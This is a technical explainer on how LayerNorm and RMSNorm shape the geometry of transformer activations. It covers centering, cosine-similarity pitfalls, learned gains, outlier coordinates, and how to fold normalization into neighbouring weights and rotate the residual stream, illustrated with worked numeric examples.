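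The offset can also distort comparisons between interpretability methods. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. To check whether a dictionary is reliable, researchers train two and compare their directions by cosine. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined a variant that builds its dictionary from centroids, the average vectors of clusters of activations. In layer 6 of Pythia-160m, the mean cosine between pairs of centroids was 0.362 before dataset centering and 0.002 after it. In DINOv2, a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. Without centering, directions close to the data's average have a high cosine with each other even if they represent different things. The paper compares them to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are.

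A researcher can remove the offset from an analysis, but the model's components still receive it, because LayerNorm divides the whole vector by one number and so keeps the offset in proportion to the rest. The vectors p₁ and p₂ both have a scale of 3.16 and normalize to (1.26, −0.63, 0.63, −1.26) and (0.63, −1.26, 1.26, −0.63). With a gain of one and no bias, a neuron with reading weights (1, 0, 0, 0) receives 1.26 from p₁ and 0.63 from p₂, both positive. After dataset centering, the first coordinates are 1 and −1, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron receives inputs of opposite sign.

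The order of the steps also matters. Normalizing first and then subtracting the average of the normalized vectors leaves (0.32, 0.32, −0.32, −0.32) for p₁, which is the part of the component's input specific to that token. Subtracting the average first and then normalizing gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is 3.16 times too large because the scale is then computed without the offset.

### Centering the unembedding vectors

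A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final normalized vector, after the gain and bias are applied. The unembedding vectors also share an offset. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small they have a mean cosine of 0.518 with their average vector. After the average is subtracted from each, their mean cosine with that same average vector is −0.005.

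Dataset centering of the unembedding vectors doesn't change the model's predictions, unlike dataset centering in the residual stream. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) explain in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that it lowers every logit by the same amount, the dot product of the average unembedding vector and the final vector. If two logits are 9 and 7, subtracting 8 from both gives 1 and −1. The difference is still 2, and the probabilities depend only on such differences. The uncentered cosine therefore includes a component that doesn't affect the output, much as the raw cosine of two residual vectors includes the all-ones direction that LayerNorm removes.

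According to Stollenwerk and colleagues, early work described the vectors as crowded into a narrow cone. In 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their center, and that the cone came mainly from a shift common to all of them. A 2025 study traced the shift to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

Researchers often scale unembedding vectors to length 1 to compare their directions, but they should subtract the average vector first. Yamagiwa and colleagues showed this with the dot product of each unembedding vector and the final LayerNorm's bias, the part of a token's logit that doesn't depend on the text. Scaling alone almost eliminated the correlation between the original and new dot products, but the correlation remained strong when the vectors were centered first. This is because the average vector contributes the same amount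 to every token's dot product. Dividing by each vector's length makes this amount vary from token to token, which can hide the real differences.

### The average cosine after dataset centering

Once a researcher has subtracted the average, the mean cosine between pairs contains almost no information. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves this in one step. Centered vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying out that squared length gives the squared length of each vector plus the dot product of every ordered pair of different vectors. For K vectors of equal length r,

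0 = K · r² + K(K − 1) · r² · (mean pairwise cosine)

The mean pairwise cosine is therefore −1/(K − 1), however the vectors are arranged. For the four centered vectors from the start of this section, two pairs have a cosine of −1 and four pairs have a cosine of 0, so the mean is −1/3, which matches the formula for K = 4.

This affects research on neural collapse, a pattern in image classifiers late in training. The average vectors of the K classes move into an arrangement in which every pair has the same cosine, −1/(K − 1). Finding this value as the mean cosine in a language model does not establish the same arrangement, since the four vectors above have the right mean but no pair has a cosine of −1/3. Abrahao withdrew claims of such an arrangement from an earlier version of the same work and recommends examining how much the individual cosines vary. If the vectors have different lengths,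 the mean cosine can differ from −1/(K − 1), although an exact version of the identity still holds for the dot products.

The identity also implies that the average cosine between many centered centroids of similar length is close to zero, at −1/(K − 1), even if the centroids form a few tight clusters. It holds only approximately for Pythia-160m and DINOv2, because Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average of the activations rather than that of the centroids. They describe the near-zero values in these models as consistent with centroids spread evenly in all directions, but the values don't distinguish that arrangement from others. The fall from 0.362 to 0.002 is still good evidence that an offset caused the original similarity.

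### Coordinates that dominate the cosine

A few very large coordinates can nearly determine a cosine. The vectors (10, 1, 0, −1) and (10, −1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.96, although their last three coordinates are opposite. Centering the coordinates only reduces it to 0.95. In wide models, the angle to the all-ones direction doesn't reveal the problem, because even a vector with a single nonzero coordinate is nearly orthogonal to that direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle is 89.1 degrees.

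Timkey and van Schijndel drew attention to such coordinates in 2021 and called them rogue dimensions. According to Adler and colleagues' summary of that result, a few coordinates dominate similarity measures while contributing little to the model's behavior. Researchers have since found them in larger models and called them "outlier features" and "massive activations". Their values often hardly change from token to token, so they act like a constant bias. They are also connected with attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that receive much of the attention heads' weight.

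Adler and colleagues looked for coordinates whose typical size in the token averages was more than 15 times the median coordinate's in at least one layer. They found 10 of 768 in GPT-2, 25 of 2,304 in Gemma-2 2B, 14 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B.

Dataset centering removes a large coordinate only if it has the same value for every token. Otherwise the coordinate's variation remains, and it can still be larger than the other coordinates. Suppose the large coordinate is 8 for half the tokens and 12 for the rest. After centering it is −2 or 2. Two tokens such as (2, 1, 0, −1) and (2, −1, 0, 1) then have a cosine of 0.33, even though their remaining coordinates are opposite.

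One remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across the dataset. Brzozowski and Chung object that this gives special importance to the coordinate axes, which they consider arbitrary in the residual stream. The axes aren't entirely arbitrary, because the gain multiplies along them and the dominant values occur in individual coordinates. Another problem is that the division enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which no step of LayerNorm or RMSNorm does. Leaving out the few dominant coordinates is a smaller intervention and makes it easier to see what changed.

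These coordinates still matter to the model because they largely determine the scale. For (10, 1, 0, −1), the scale is 4.39, and the second and fourth coordinates differ by 0.46 after normalization. If the first coordinate rises to 12, the scale becomes 5.24 and that difference shrinks to 0.38. Adler and colleagues encountered this effect when they predicted each token's average vector layer by layer, replacing each head's attention with its average over a corpus. Small errors in the dominant coordinates spread to all the others through the shared scale. Fixing the dominant coordinates at their corpus values raised the cosine between predicted and actual vectors in the last layer, after dataset centering, from 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and from 0.70 to 0.82 in Gemma-2. In the two Llama models, the cosine fell slightly.

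### Choosing and reporting a measure

The right centering depends on the question:

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Do two tokens give a component similar input in a LayerNorm model? | Normalized vectors, which already include coordinate centering, without dataset centering |
| Do they in an RMSNorm model? | Normalized vectors, with neither kind of centering |
| How do tokens differ from what is typical in a dataset? | Normalized vectors minus their dataset average |
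| Do two vocabulary tokens gain and lose probability together? | Unembedding vectors minus the vocabulary average |
| How far has the residual vector itself moved? | Residual vectors before normalization, by distance |

The first three comparisons should include the gain if the aim is to describe exactly what a component receives.

For a LayerNorm model, the first step is to measure the angle between each studied token's vector and the all-ones direction, and to look at the whole distribution. If all the angles are close to 90 degrees, coordinate centering will hardly matter. If they aren't, as in GPT-2 XL, the cosines before and after centering can differ considerably, and the cosines after centering describe what the components receive.

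Researchers who center vectors on a dataset average should state which texts and tokens went into it, because a different dataset gives a different offset. They should also report the length of the average vector and the typical distance of the vectors from it, so that readers can judge how much of the original similarity came from the offset. For the centered vectors, a histogram of pairwise cosines is more useful than the mean cosine. Repeating the calculation without the dominant coordinates shows whether the result depends on them.

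A report that compares averages of many vectors should also include how much the individual vectors vary. Abrahao grouped late-layer vectors by the token that came next in the text. In 13 of 14 models, 79–91% of the variance was within these groups, so two group averages can be close together while most of the groups' members are far apart.

A cosine should come with a distance or a ratio of lengths whenever length matters. In Qwen-3-14B, fixing the dominant coordinates improved the mean cosine of Adler and colleagues' predictions from 0.816 to 0.826, but increased the prediction error, measured as a distance relative to the spread of the vectors, from 0.640 to 0.721.

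As a baseline for this result, Abrahao generated random points with the same variances and correlations as the real vectors but no linguistic structure. Earlier comparisons had found that clusters of real vectors were hundreds of times better separated than randomly shuffled groups. The random points reproduced that separation to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75.

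## The learned gain: how it stretches directions and what can be read from it

The learned gain multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, whereas centering and division treat every coordinate alike. The gain therefore changes the angles between normalized vectors as well as their lengths, and anyone who moves a direction between the residual stream and a component's input has to account for this. The gain values are easy to inspect, but using them to rank coordinates by importance is much less reliable than using them to calculate these geometric changes.

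### From a sphere to a tilted ellipsoid

The gain g = (2, 1, 1, 1), with no bias, turns the normalized vectors (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) into (2, 1, −1, −1) and (2, −1, 1, −1). The vectors are perpendicular before the gain, but afterward their cosine is 3/7, or about 0.43, because the gain doubles the first coordinate, one of the two in which they agree.

Both vectors grow from length 2 to length 2.65. Other points of the sphere grow by different amounts:

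| Normalized vector | After the gain | New length |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 1, −1, −1) | 2.65 |
| (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (3.46, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 3.61 |

The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and tilts the plane that contains it. For example, a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) turns the normalized vector (1, 1, −1, −1) into (2, 1, −1, −1), whose coordinates add up to 1 instead of 0. Dividing each coordinate by its gain brings the sum back to zero: 2/2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Riechers states the general result that every output of LayerNorm, once the bias is subtracted, is perpendicular to the vector of reciprocals 1/g, here (½, 1, 1, 1). This vector is 13.9 degrees away from the all-ones direction, so the plane has tilted by the same angle.

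Riechers also gives the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, which are the distances from its center to its surface along its axes. Each length is √(dζ), where ζ is a nonzero eigenvalue of ΠG²Π and G is the matrix with the gain on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves. In this example, the centered vector (3, −1, −1, −1) gives the largest eigenvalue. Multiplying it by the squared gains (4, 1, 1, 1) gives (12, −1, −1, −1), and centering that gives (9.75, −3.25, −3.25, −3.25), which is 3.25 times the original vector. The other two nonzero eigenvalues are 1, so the semi-axes have lengths √13 ≈ 3.61, 2 and 2.

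Riechers notes that the eigenvectors of ΠG²Π don't point along the axes of the ellipsoid, and constructs a second matrix whose eigenvectors do. Multiplying the eigenvectors of ΠG²Π by the gain also gives the directions of the axes. For example, (3, −1, −1, −1) becomes (6, −1, −1, −1), the direction of the longest vector in the table.

RMSNorm doesn't center its input, so there is no plane for the gain to tilt. The ellipsoid's axes are the coordinate axes, and its semi-axes have lengths √d · |gᵢ|, here 4, 2, 2 and 2.

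Under LayerNorm, a coordinate removed by a gain of exactly zero can be recovered if the other gains are nonzero, because normalized coordinates add up to zero. With g = (0, 1, 1, 1), the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) becomes (0, 1, −1, −1), and the direction missing from all outputs is the first coordinate axis. The reading weights can reconstruct the first coordinate as minus the sum of the other three. If two gains are zero, the weights can reconstruct only the sum of the two missing coordinates. Under RMSNorm, no weighted sum of the outputs recovers a missing coordinate.

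### Similarity after the gain

The dot product of two vectors after the gain is

(g ⊙ x̂)·(g ⊙ ŷ) = Σ gᵢ² x̂ᵢ ŷᵢ = x̂ᵀG²ŷ

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. For the two perpendicular vectors above, this is 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3. A coordinate with a gain of 2 counts four times as much as one with a gain of 1, and the sign of the gain makes no difference. Mathematicians call G² a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. With it, a researcher can work out every length, angle and distance after the gain from the normalized vectors alone.

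On the sphere, cosine and distance rank pairs in the same order, but on the ellipsoid they can disagree again. The gain raises the cosine between the two example vectors from 0 to 0.43 but leaves them 2.83 apart, because they differ only in the second and third coordinates, which it doesn't scale. Any bias moves the whole ellipsoid away from the origin, which changes cosines but not distances, so the bias should be subtracted before comparing directions.

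Each normalization has its own gain. Suppose a second component reads the same residual vectors through the gain (1, 2, 1, 1). The pair becomes (1, 2, −1, −1) and (1, −2, 1, −1), with a cosine of −0.43. Two residual vectors can therefore be fairly similar at the input of an attention block and fairly dissimilar at the input of the MLP that follows. A block usually has just one gain. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Llama-style models the query, key and value matrices share one gain, and both input matrices of the MLP share another.

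### Moving directions back through the gain

Researchers often find a vector at a component's input and want the corresponding direction in the residual stream. The conversion depends on what the vector represents. Let u = (2, 1, −1, −1), with the same gain (2, 1, 1, 1).

If u is a pattern of activity, such as the difference between a component's average inputs for two groups of prompts, it has already passed through the gain, and dividing by the gain gives (1, 1, −1, −1). The gain likewise multiplies any vector that a block writes into the stream before that vector reaches the next component.

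If u is a neuron's reading weights, the gain multiplies u rather than dividing it, because the neuron computes u·(g ⊙ x̂), which equals (g ⊙ u)·x̂. Here g ⊙ u is (4, 1, −1, −1). Because x̂ is centered, any part of this vector in the all-ones direction contributes nothing, and centering the vector removes that part, leaving (3.25, 0.25, −1.75, −1.75). The neuron's input is the dot product of this centered vector with the residual vector, divided by the scale.

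The two answers are about 31 degrees apart. A normalized vector of (1, 1, −1, −1), the first answer, gives the neuron an input of 7. The second answer, scaled to lie on the sphere, is (1.59, 0.12, −0.86, −0.86) and gives 8.19, the largest input any normalized vector can produce. The first direction reproduces the pattern u at the component's input, while the second excites a neuron with weights u as much as possible. The two directions coincide if all gains are equal, and the angle between them grows as the gains become more uneven. With a gain of (10, 1, 1, 1) and u = (10, 1, −1, −1), they are 54 degrees apart.

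Dividing by the gain has two pitfalls. First, a gain close to zero magnifies any error in its coordinate, so a noisy estimate of u can become mostly noise. Second, under LayerNorm, a pattern can be a difference between inputs only if it is perpendicular to 1/g. Differences between recorded inputs always meet this condition because the bias cancels. Classifier weights usually don't, and they are reading directions anyway.

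Differences between neurons' weights along the 1/g direction can be misleading. For example, adding (½, 1, 1, 1) to u gives (2.5, 2, 0, 0). Multiplying by the gain gives (5, 2, 0, 0), and centering gives (3.25, 0.25, −1.75, −1.75), the same result as for u. The two sets of weights are 34 degrees apart, but with no LayerNorm bias, neurons with these weights always receive the same input. A bias would add a constant difference. Neurons should therefore be compared after multiplying their weights by the gain and centering them.

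### Does a large gain mark an important coordinate?

A cosine measured after the gain depends partly on how training happened to divide a product between the gain and the weights that read its output. For example, a neuron with reading weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and the gain (2, 1, 1, 1) receives 3 from the normalized vector (1, 1, −1, −1). With the weights (0.1, 1, 0, 0) and the gain (20, 1, 1, 1), it also receives 3, and the two versions agree for every other input. Making this change to the gain and to every matrix that shares it leaves the model's function unchanged. But the gain's first entry is now ten times larger, and the cosine after the gain between the two vectors from the start of this section rises from 0.43 to 0.99. The sign of each entry is just as arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that a pre-norm model loses nothing if all its gains have to be positive, because the minus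 signs can be moved into the weights.

Duersch, Es-Sebbani and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal*, call this a gauge freedom and look for quantities that it doesn't affect. One is the product of the two factors' sizes. For a coordinate of the residual stream, this is the absolute gain times the length of the corresponding column in the reading matrices that share that gain (2 × 1 = 20 × 0.1 in the example). Duersch and colleagues train models with a penalty on both factors and prove that, at equilibrium, a weighted geometric mean of the two sizes equals the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise without that coordinate. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the product measures only how strongly the component is connected to the coordinate. The coordinate's direct contribution also depends on its typical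 size in the normalized vector.

However, training doesn't divide the product between the gain and the next matrix at random. Wang and colleagues asked why models need gains when the next matrices could apply the same scaling. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, 80,640 (0.008%) are gains. But when the team trained a 0.12-billion-parameter model without gains, its final loss was about 0.028 higher than with them. Part of that gap came from using a learning rate chosen for the model with gains, and tuning the rate separately reduced the gap to about 0.015.

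They explain the remaining benefit with a simplified model, in which a gain and a matrix together learn a fixed linear function of the normalized vector. Let w be the column of weights for one coordinate, g its gain, a = g·w the product that affects the output, and a* the correct value of that product. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

change in w = g · (a* − a)

change in g = w·(a* − a)

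Therefore g² and |w|² change at the same rate, 2g · w·(a* − a), and their difference stays constant. Gains start at 1 and the weights here start at 0, so g² − |w|² = 1 throughout. The gain grows with the column, and a larger gain speeds up further changes in a. Wang and colleagues prove that at every moment after the start, this model has a lower loss than one without a gain.

In this setting, a large gain marks an important coordinate. Solving for the gain gives g² = (1 + √(1 + 4|a|²))/2, where |a| is the length of the coordinate's final product, so coordinates with lengths 0, 2 and 6 have gains of 1, 1.60 and 2.55. But the formula depends on the starting values and on plain gradient descent, and it cannot give a gain below 1, whereas real models have gains far below 1.

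Gain values also depend on the training recipe, including its use of weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. According to Wang and colleagues, the code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs in whether it applies weight decay to gains. In another simplified setting, they prove that if weight decay applies to the weights but not the gains, the expected squared length of the gain vector eventually exceeds any limit. A gain of 3 in one model and 1 in another may therefore reflect only a difference in training settings.

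### Outlier coordinates

In current models, large gains do not always mark the important coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies coordinates of the residual stream that are very large for almost every token. Coordinate 304 is one of these in a model with 24.6 billion parameters. Most gains in that model are close to 1, but the gain of coordinate 304 departs from 1 in every layer and falls as low as 0.004. The residual vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so no normalized coordinate can exceed √2048, or about 45. In the layer with the lowest gain, coordinate 304 therefore contributes at most 0.18 to a component's input vector.

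Qiu and colleagues argue that such a coordinate acts through the scale. Take x = (9, 3, 3, 1) under RMSNorm with a gain of (0.01, 1, 1, 1). The root mean square is 5, and the output is (0.018, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). If the first coordinate rises to 19, the root mean square becomes 9.75 and the output becomes (0.019, 0.31, 0.31, 0.10). The first output value barely changes, while the others are roughly halved. A block can therefore shrink the other coordinates that later components read by writing to this one, and the small gain keeps this coordinate itself small in their input.

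Their experiments support this account. In models with 2 billion parameters, capping activations at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006, and capping them at 100 made training diverge. Much of the instability came from outliers connected with attention. In a model with a gate that reduces these outliers, training did not diverge with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by 0.003. Qiu and colleagues also added a small learned gate after each normalization in the 24.6-billion-parameter model, to give it another way to rescale its inputs. The persistent outlier largely disappeared, and the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73 instead of 0.004. This suggests that the tiny gain served to suppress the outlier after the division.

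So a coordinate can strongly affect a component that hardly reads it. Setting its gain to zero would change little, but setting the coordinate to zero in the residual stream would enlarge all the others after normalization. Duersch and colleagues met the same problem when removing coordinates from RMSNorm models, and they modified the normalization to avoid the sudden change.

Older work on BERT found the opposite pattern. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that one outlier coordinate, number 557, is among the six largest gains in the first LayerNorm of each of BERT's first ten layers. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, searched for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. In their copy of BERT-base these were 308 and 381. (The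 positions are specific to one set of weights, since another published copy of BERT-base has its outliers elsewhere.) They then set gains and biases to zero, always in pairs, and measured the prediction loss:

| Pairs set to zero | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| 24 random pairs | 2.32 |
| The 24 largest gains and their biases | 2.74 |
| The 24 largest biases and their gains | 3.42 |
| Coordinates 308 and 381 in all 12 layers | 4.53 |

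Removing the gain and bias together at coordinates with large gains had more effect than doing so at random coordinates, but less than at coordinates with large biases, and much less than at two coordinates that stood out throughout the model. Because the gain was never removed alone, these tests don't isolate its effect.

The position of the normalization may explain the difference between BERT and the newer models. In a post-norm model such as BERT, a large gain produces a large coordinate in the residual stream. That coordinate is an input to the next block and also part of the next sum, so rescaling the block's input weights alone can't compensate for a change in the gain. In a pre-norm model, the gain affects only one component's copy of the vector. Kovaleva and colleagues tested one pre-norm model, GPT-2, but in it they changed the MLP's output weights instead of the gains.

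In a pre-norm model, an unusually large or small gain is a good reason to examine a coordinate. To find out what the coordinate does, a researcher also needs the reading weights, the coordinate's typical size and its share of the scale.

### Why individual coordinates stand out

The gain acts along the coordinate axes, so when the gains are unequal, vectors of equal length come out longer or shorter depending on how they lie relative to those axes. Without the gain, RMSNorm has no preferred axes, since rotating a vector before or after the division gives the same result. The same is true if all gains are equal, because multiplying by a single number only changes the radius of the sphere. ScaleNorm, a variant that Zhang and colleagues mention, uses one learned number in place of the gain vector. LayerNorm with equal gains still singles out the all-ones direction, but it favors no coordinate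 over another.

In a pre-norm model, though, the next matrices can absorb the gain, so unequal gains add nothing to what the model can compute. In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream should then be no more meaningful than random directions. Researchers call a basis, or set of axes, privileged if its directions do carry more information than random ones. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why real models have a privileged basis. They confidently ruled out layer normalization as the source and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. For a gradient of (3, 1, 0, 0), Adam's first step is equally large in the first two coordinates, whereas plain gradient descent moves three times as far in the first as in the second. Adam's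 steps therefore depend on the choice of axes.

Two later experiments support this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a GPT-2 model trained with a version of RMSNorm with one gain for all coordinates. The outliers remained, but they depended on the optimizer. Kurtosis, which measures how strongly extreme values dominate a distribution, is 3 for a normal distribution. The kurtosis of the activations was 140 after training with Adam and about 3 after training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't adjust the step for each parameter. The SGD model also learned most slowly and predicted text worst, so weaker training could account for part of the difference. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* likewise reports no privileged basis in a small language model trained with SGD.

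Individual coordinates are slightly more informative than random directions, but far less informative than well-chosen ones. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared Pythia-160M with other language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other and measured the correlation on new sentences. Then they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The difference is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. They had similar advantages when matched to brain recordings and to linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. Rotations chosen to maximize the match did much better than the original axes in every model.

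De Varda and colleagues also followed the advantage through training in Pythia models of five sizes. It averaged 0.003 at the start, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. They infer from this that the architecture contributes little. That inference is weaker for the gain, because all gains normally start at 1 and can't favor any coordinate until training changes them. The experiment with a single shared gain is better evidence, but it measured outliers, not whether coordinates match across models. Repeating de Varda and colleagues' comparison on models with a single shared gain would separate the effect of the gain from that of Adam.

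## Rewriting a model so that only the division remains

Folding moves the gain, bias and mean subtraction of a pre-norm model's normalizations into the neighbouring weights. The resulting model computes the same function, but its normalizations only divide. Researchers no longer have to track the gain separately, and the weights lose the parts that never affect the output.

### The steps in order

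Take one neuron with reading weights w and its own bias c. From a LayerNorm with gain g and bias b, it receives

w·(g ⊙ x̂ + b) + c = (g ⊙ w)·x̂ + (w·b + c)

The right-hand side already contains the first two of the five steps:

1. Multiply the reading weights by the gain: w′ = g ⊙ w. Multiplying a coordinate by its gain and then by its weight is the same as multiplying it once by their product.
2. Move the LayerNorm bias into the neuron's bias: c′ = c + w·b. Since b is the same for every token, its contribution is a constant. The formula uses the original w, because LayerNorm adds b after applying the gain.
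3. Center the reading weights: w″ = Πw′, which subtracts from each weight the mean of the neuron's weights. The coordinates of x̂ add up to zero, so this doesn't change the dot product.
4. Center everything that enters the residual stream: v′ = Πv for every token embedding, positional embedding, output bias and vector of writing weights. Every component that reads the stream subtracts the mean anyway.
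5. Optionally, center the unembedding over the vocabulary: subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, and the average unembedding bias from each token's bias. This lowers all logits at a position by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

The unembedding matrix also reads the stream, so steps 1 to 3 apply to it too. Step 3 is coordinate centering, and step 5 is dataset centering with the vocabulary as the dataset.

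In four dimensions, a single neuron has a 4-by-1 reading matrix. Let its entries be (3, 1, 2, −1) and its bias 1, and let LayerNorm have gain (2, 1, 1, 1) and bias (1, 0, 0, 1). The residual vector (9, 3, 3, 1) normalizes to (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1), and LayerNorm's output is (4.33, −0.33, −0.33, 0). The neuron receives 12 from the dot product and 1 from its bias, 13 in total. Folding preserves this total:

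| After step | Reading weights | Dot product with x̂ | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1, 2, −1) | 10 | 2 from LayerNorm, 1 from the neuron | 13 |
| 2 | (6, 1, 2, −1) | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | (4, −1, 0, −3) | 10 | 3 | 13 |

The order of the steps matters. Using the weights from step 1 to compute the new bias would make it 6, so the neuron's input would be 3 too high for every token. Centering the weights before multiplying by the gain would give a dot product of 7.92 instead of 10. The code must also take the mean over the stream's coordinates, not over the neurons. The correct axis depends on the library, because some store each neuron's weights as a row and others as a column. On a 4-by-1 matrix, a mean along the wrong axis covers a single entry, so subtracting it sets every weight to zero.

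All matrices that share a normalization need the first three steps, which in an attention block means the query, key and value matrices. In GPT-Neo these matrices have no biases, so the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, first creates biases of zero. The library also moves the value biases into the attention block's output bias. This works because a head's attention weights add up to one, so a value bias contributes the same amount whichever tokens the head attends to. With attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, a value bias of 5 contributes 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.

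### From LayerNorm to RMSNorm

Step 4 makes LayerNorm's mean subtraction redundant. The vector (9, 3, 3, 1) was the sum of an embedding (4, 2, 0, 1), an attention output (3, 0, 2, −1) and an MLP output (2, 1, 1, 1). Centering them separately gives (2.25, 0.25, −1.75, −0.75), (2, −1, 1, −2) and (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). These add up to (5, −1, −1, −3), the same vector as centering the original sum. Its mean is zero, so its root mean square, 3, is the same as LayerNorm's scale. LayerNorm without gain and bias is therefore identical to RMSNorm on this stream, including the effect of ε.

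*Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proved this equivalence for whole pre-norm models. The equivalence requires every component, including the unembedding, to read the stream through LayerNorm. No component then receives anything from the all-ones direction, and after step 4 none writes to it, so a researcher can delete that direction everywhere. In a post-norm model, blocks read the stream directly, so the direction can affect their output.

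Jiang and colleagues store only the first d − 1 coordinates, because the last is always minus the sum of the others. For (5, −1, −1), the missing coordinate is −3, and the scale is √((27 + 9)/4) = 3 as before. This cut running time by only 1–10% in their tests, and normalization takes under 1% of inference time in GPT-3 XL and larger models. For interpretation, this means that a LayerNorm model of width 4,096 is an RMSNorm model with 4,095 usable directions, apart from a constant factor.

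The conversion doesn't work in reverse at the same width. LLaMA and similar models were trained with RMSNorm, which doesn't require their streams to be centered. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these models from converted ones, although the same code can run both.

After folding, one division per token remains at each normalization. GPT-2 XL has 97 normalizations, so a 100-token prompt involves 9,700 divisions, each with its own scale. The folded LayerNorm in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) computes each scale with ε included and lets users record it. It still subtracts the mean first, which is necessary if a user has skipped step 4 but harmless if the stream is already centered.

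### Rotating the stream

RMSNorm without a gain has no preferred axes, so a researcher can rotate the residual stream of a folded model freely. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the model's output stays the same if one matrix Q rotates all the embeddings, writing weights and reading weights. Q must be orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles. With N for RMSNorm without a gain,

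N(Qx) = Q N(x), and therefore (Qw)·N(Qx) = w·N(x)

For example, Q can switch to the four perpendicular axes (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each scaled to length 1. The centered residual vector (5, −1, −1, −3) becomes (0, 4, 4, 2), and the folded reading weights (4, −1, 0, −3) become (0, 4, 3, 1). Their dot product is still 30, and dividing by the scale, 3, gives 10 as before. The all-ones direction is now the first coordinate, which is zero in both vectors, so deleting that direction means dropping the first coordinate.

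An unfolded gain prevents this because it scales each of the original axes separately. LayerNorm's centering also prevents it, unless the rotation maps the all-ones direction to itself or its opposite, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation. For vision transformers, *GLF-Q* (2026) also rotates the positional embeddings and the class token, an extra learned vector in the input.

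Engineers use rotations to compress models. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that it can store their numbers in four bits each, where a few very large values would leave little precision for the rest. The rotation in the example turns (10, 1, 0, −1) into (5, 5, 6, 4), which has the same length but no dominant coordinate. Ashkboos and colleagues instead rotate the stream onto the directions in which it varies most and delete the others, which is an approximation, unlike deleting the all-ones direction. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on a set of tasks.

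A rotation preserves cosines and distances between residual vectors, but findings about individual coordinates no longer apply. For example, an outlier coordinate that a researcher has identified by number may have no counterpart in the rotated model.

### Common errors and their symptoms

Centering an RMSNorm model changes its logits. For example, a neuron with reading weights (0, 1, 1, 0) and a gain of one receives 1.2 under RMSNorm when the residual vector is (9, 3, 3, 1). Centering turns that vector into (5, −1, −1, −3), and the neuron then receives −0.67. TransformerLens users are therefore instructed to switch off bias folding and weight centering when they fold an RMSNorm model. In a trained model, the error can be small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. If a residual vector is at 88 degrees to the all-ones direction, centering reduces its root mean square by only 0.06%.

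Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Folding the final gain into that matrix also changes the model's input. With a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1), a token embedding of (4, 2, 0, 1) would become (8, 2, 0, 1), and every later computation would start from the wrong vector. This can be avoided by copying the matrix first and folding the gain into only the unembedding copy. AIMET, Qualcomm's toolkit for compressing models, stops with an error if a user asks it to fold and rotate while the two are still tied. Rotation alone wouldn't require separate copies, because the same rotation applies to both embedding and unembedding vectors.

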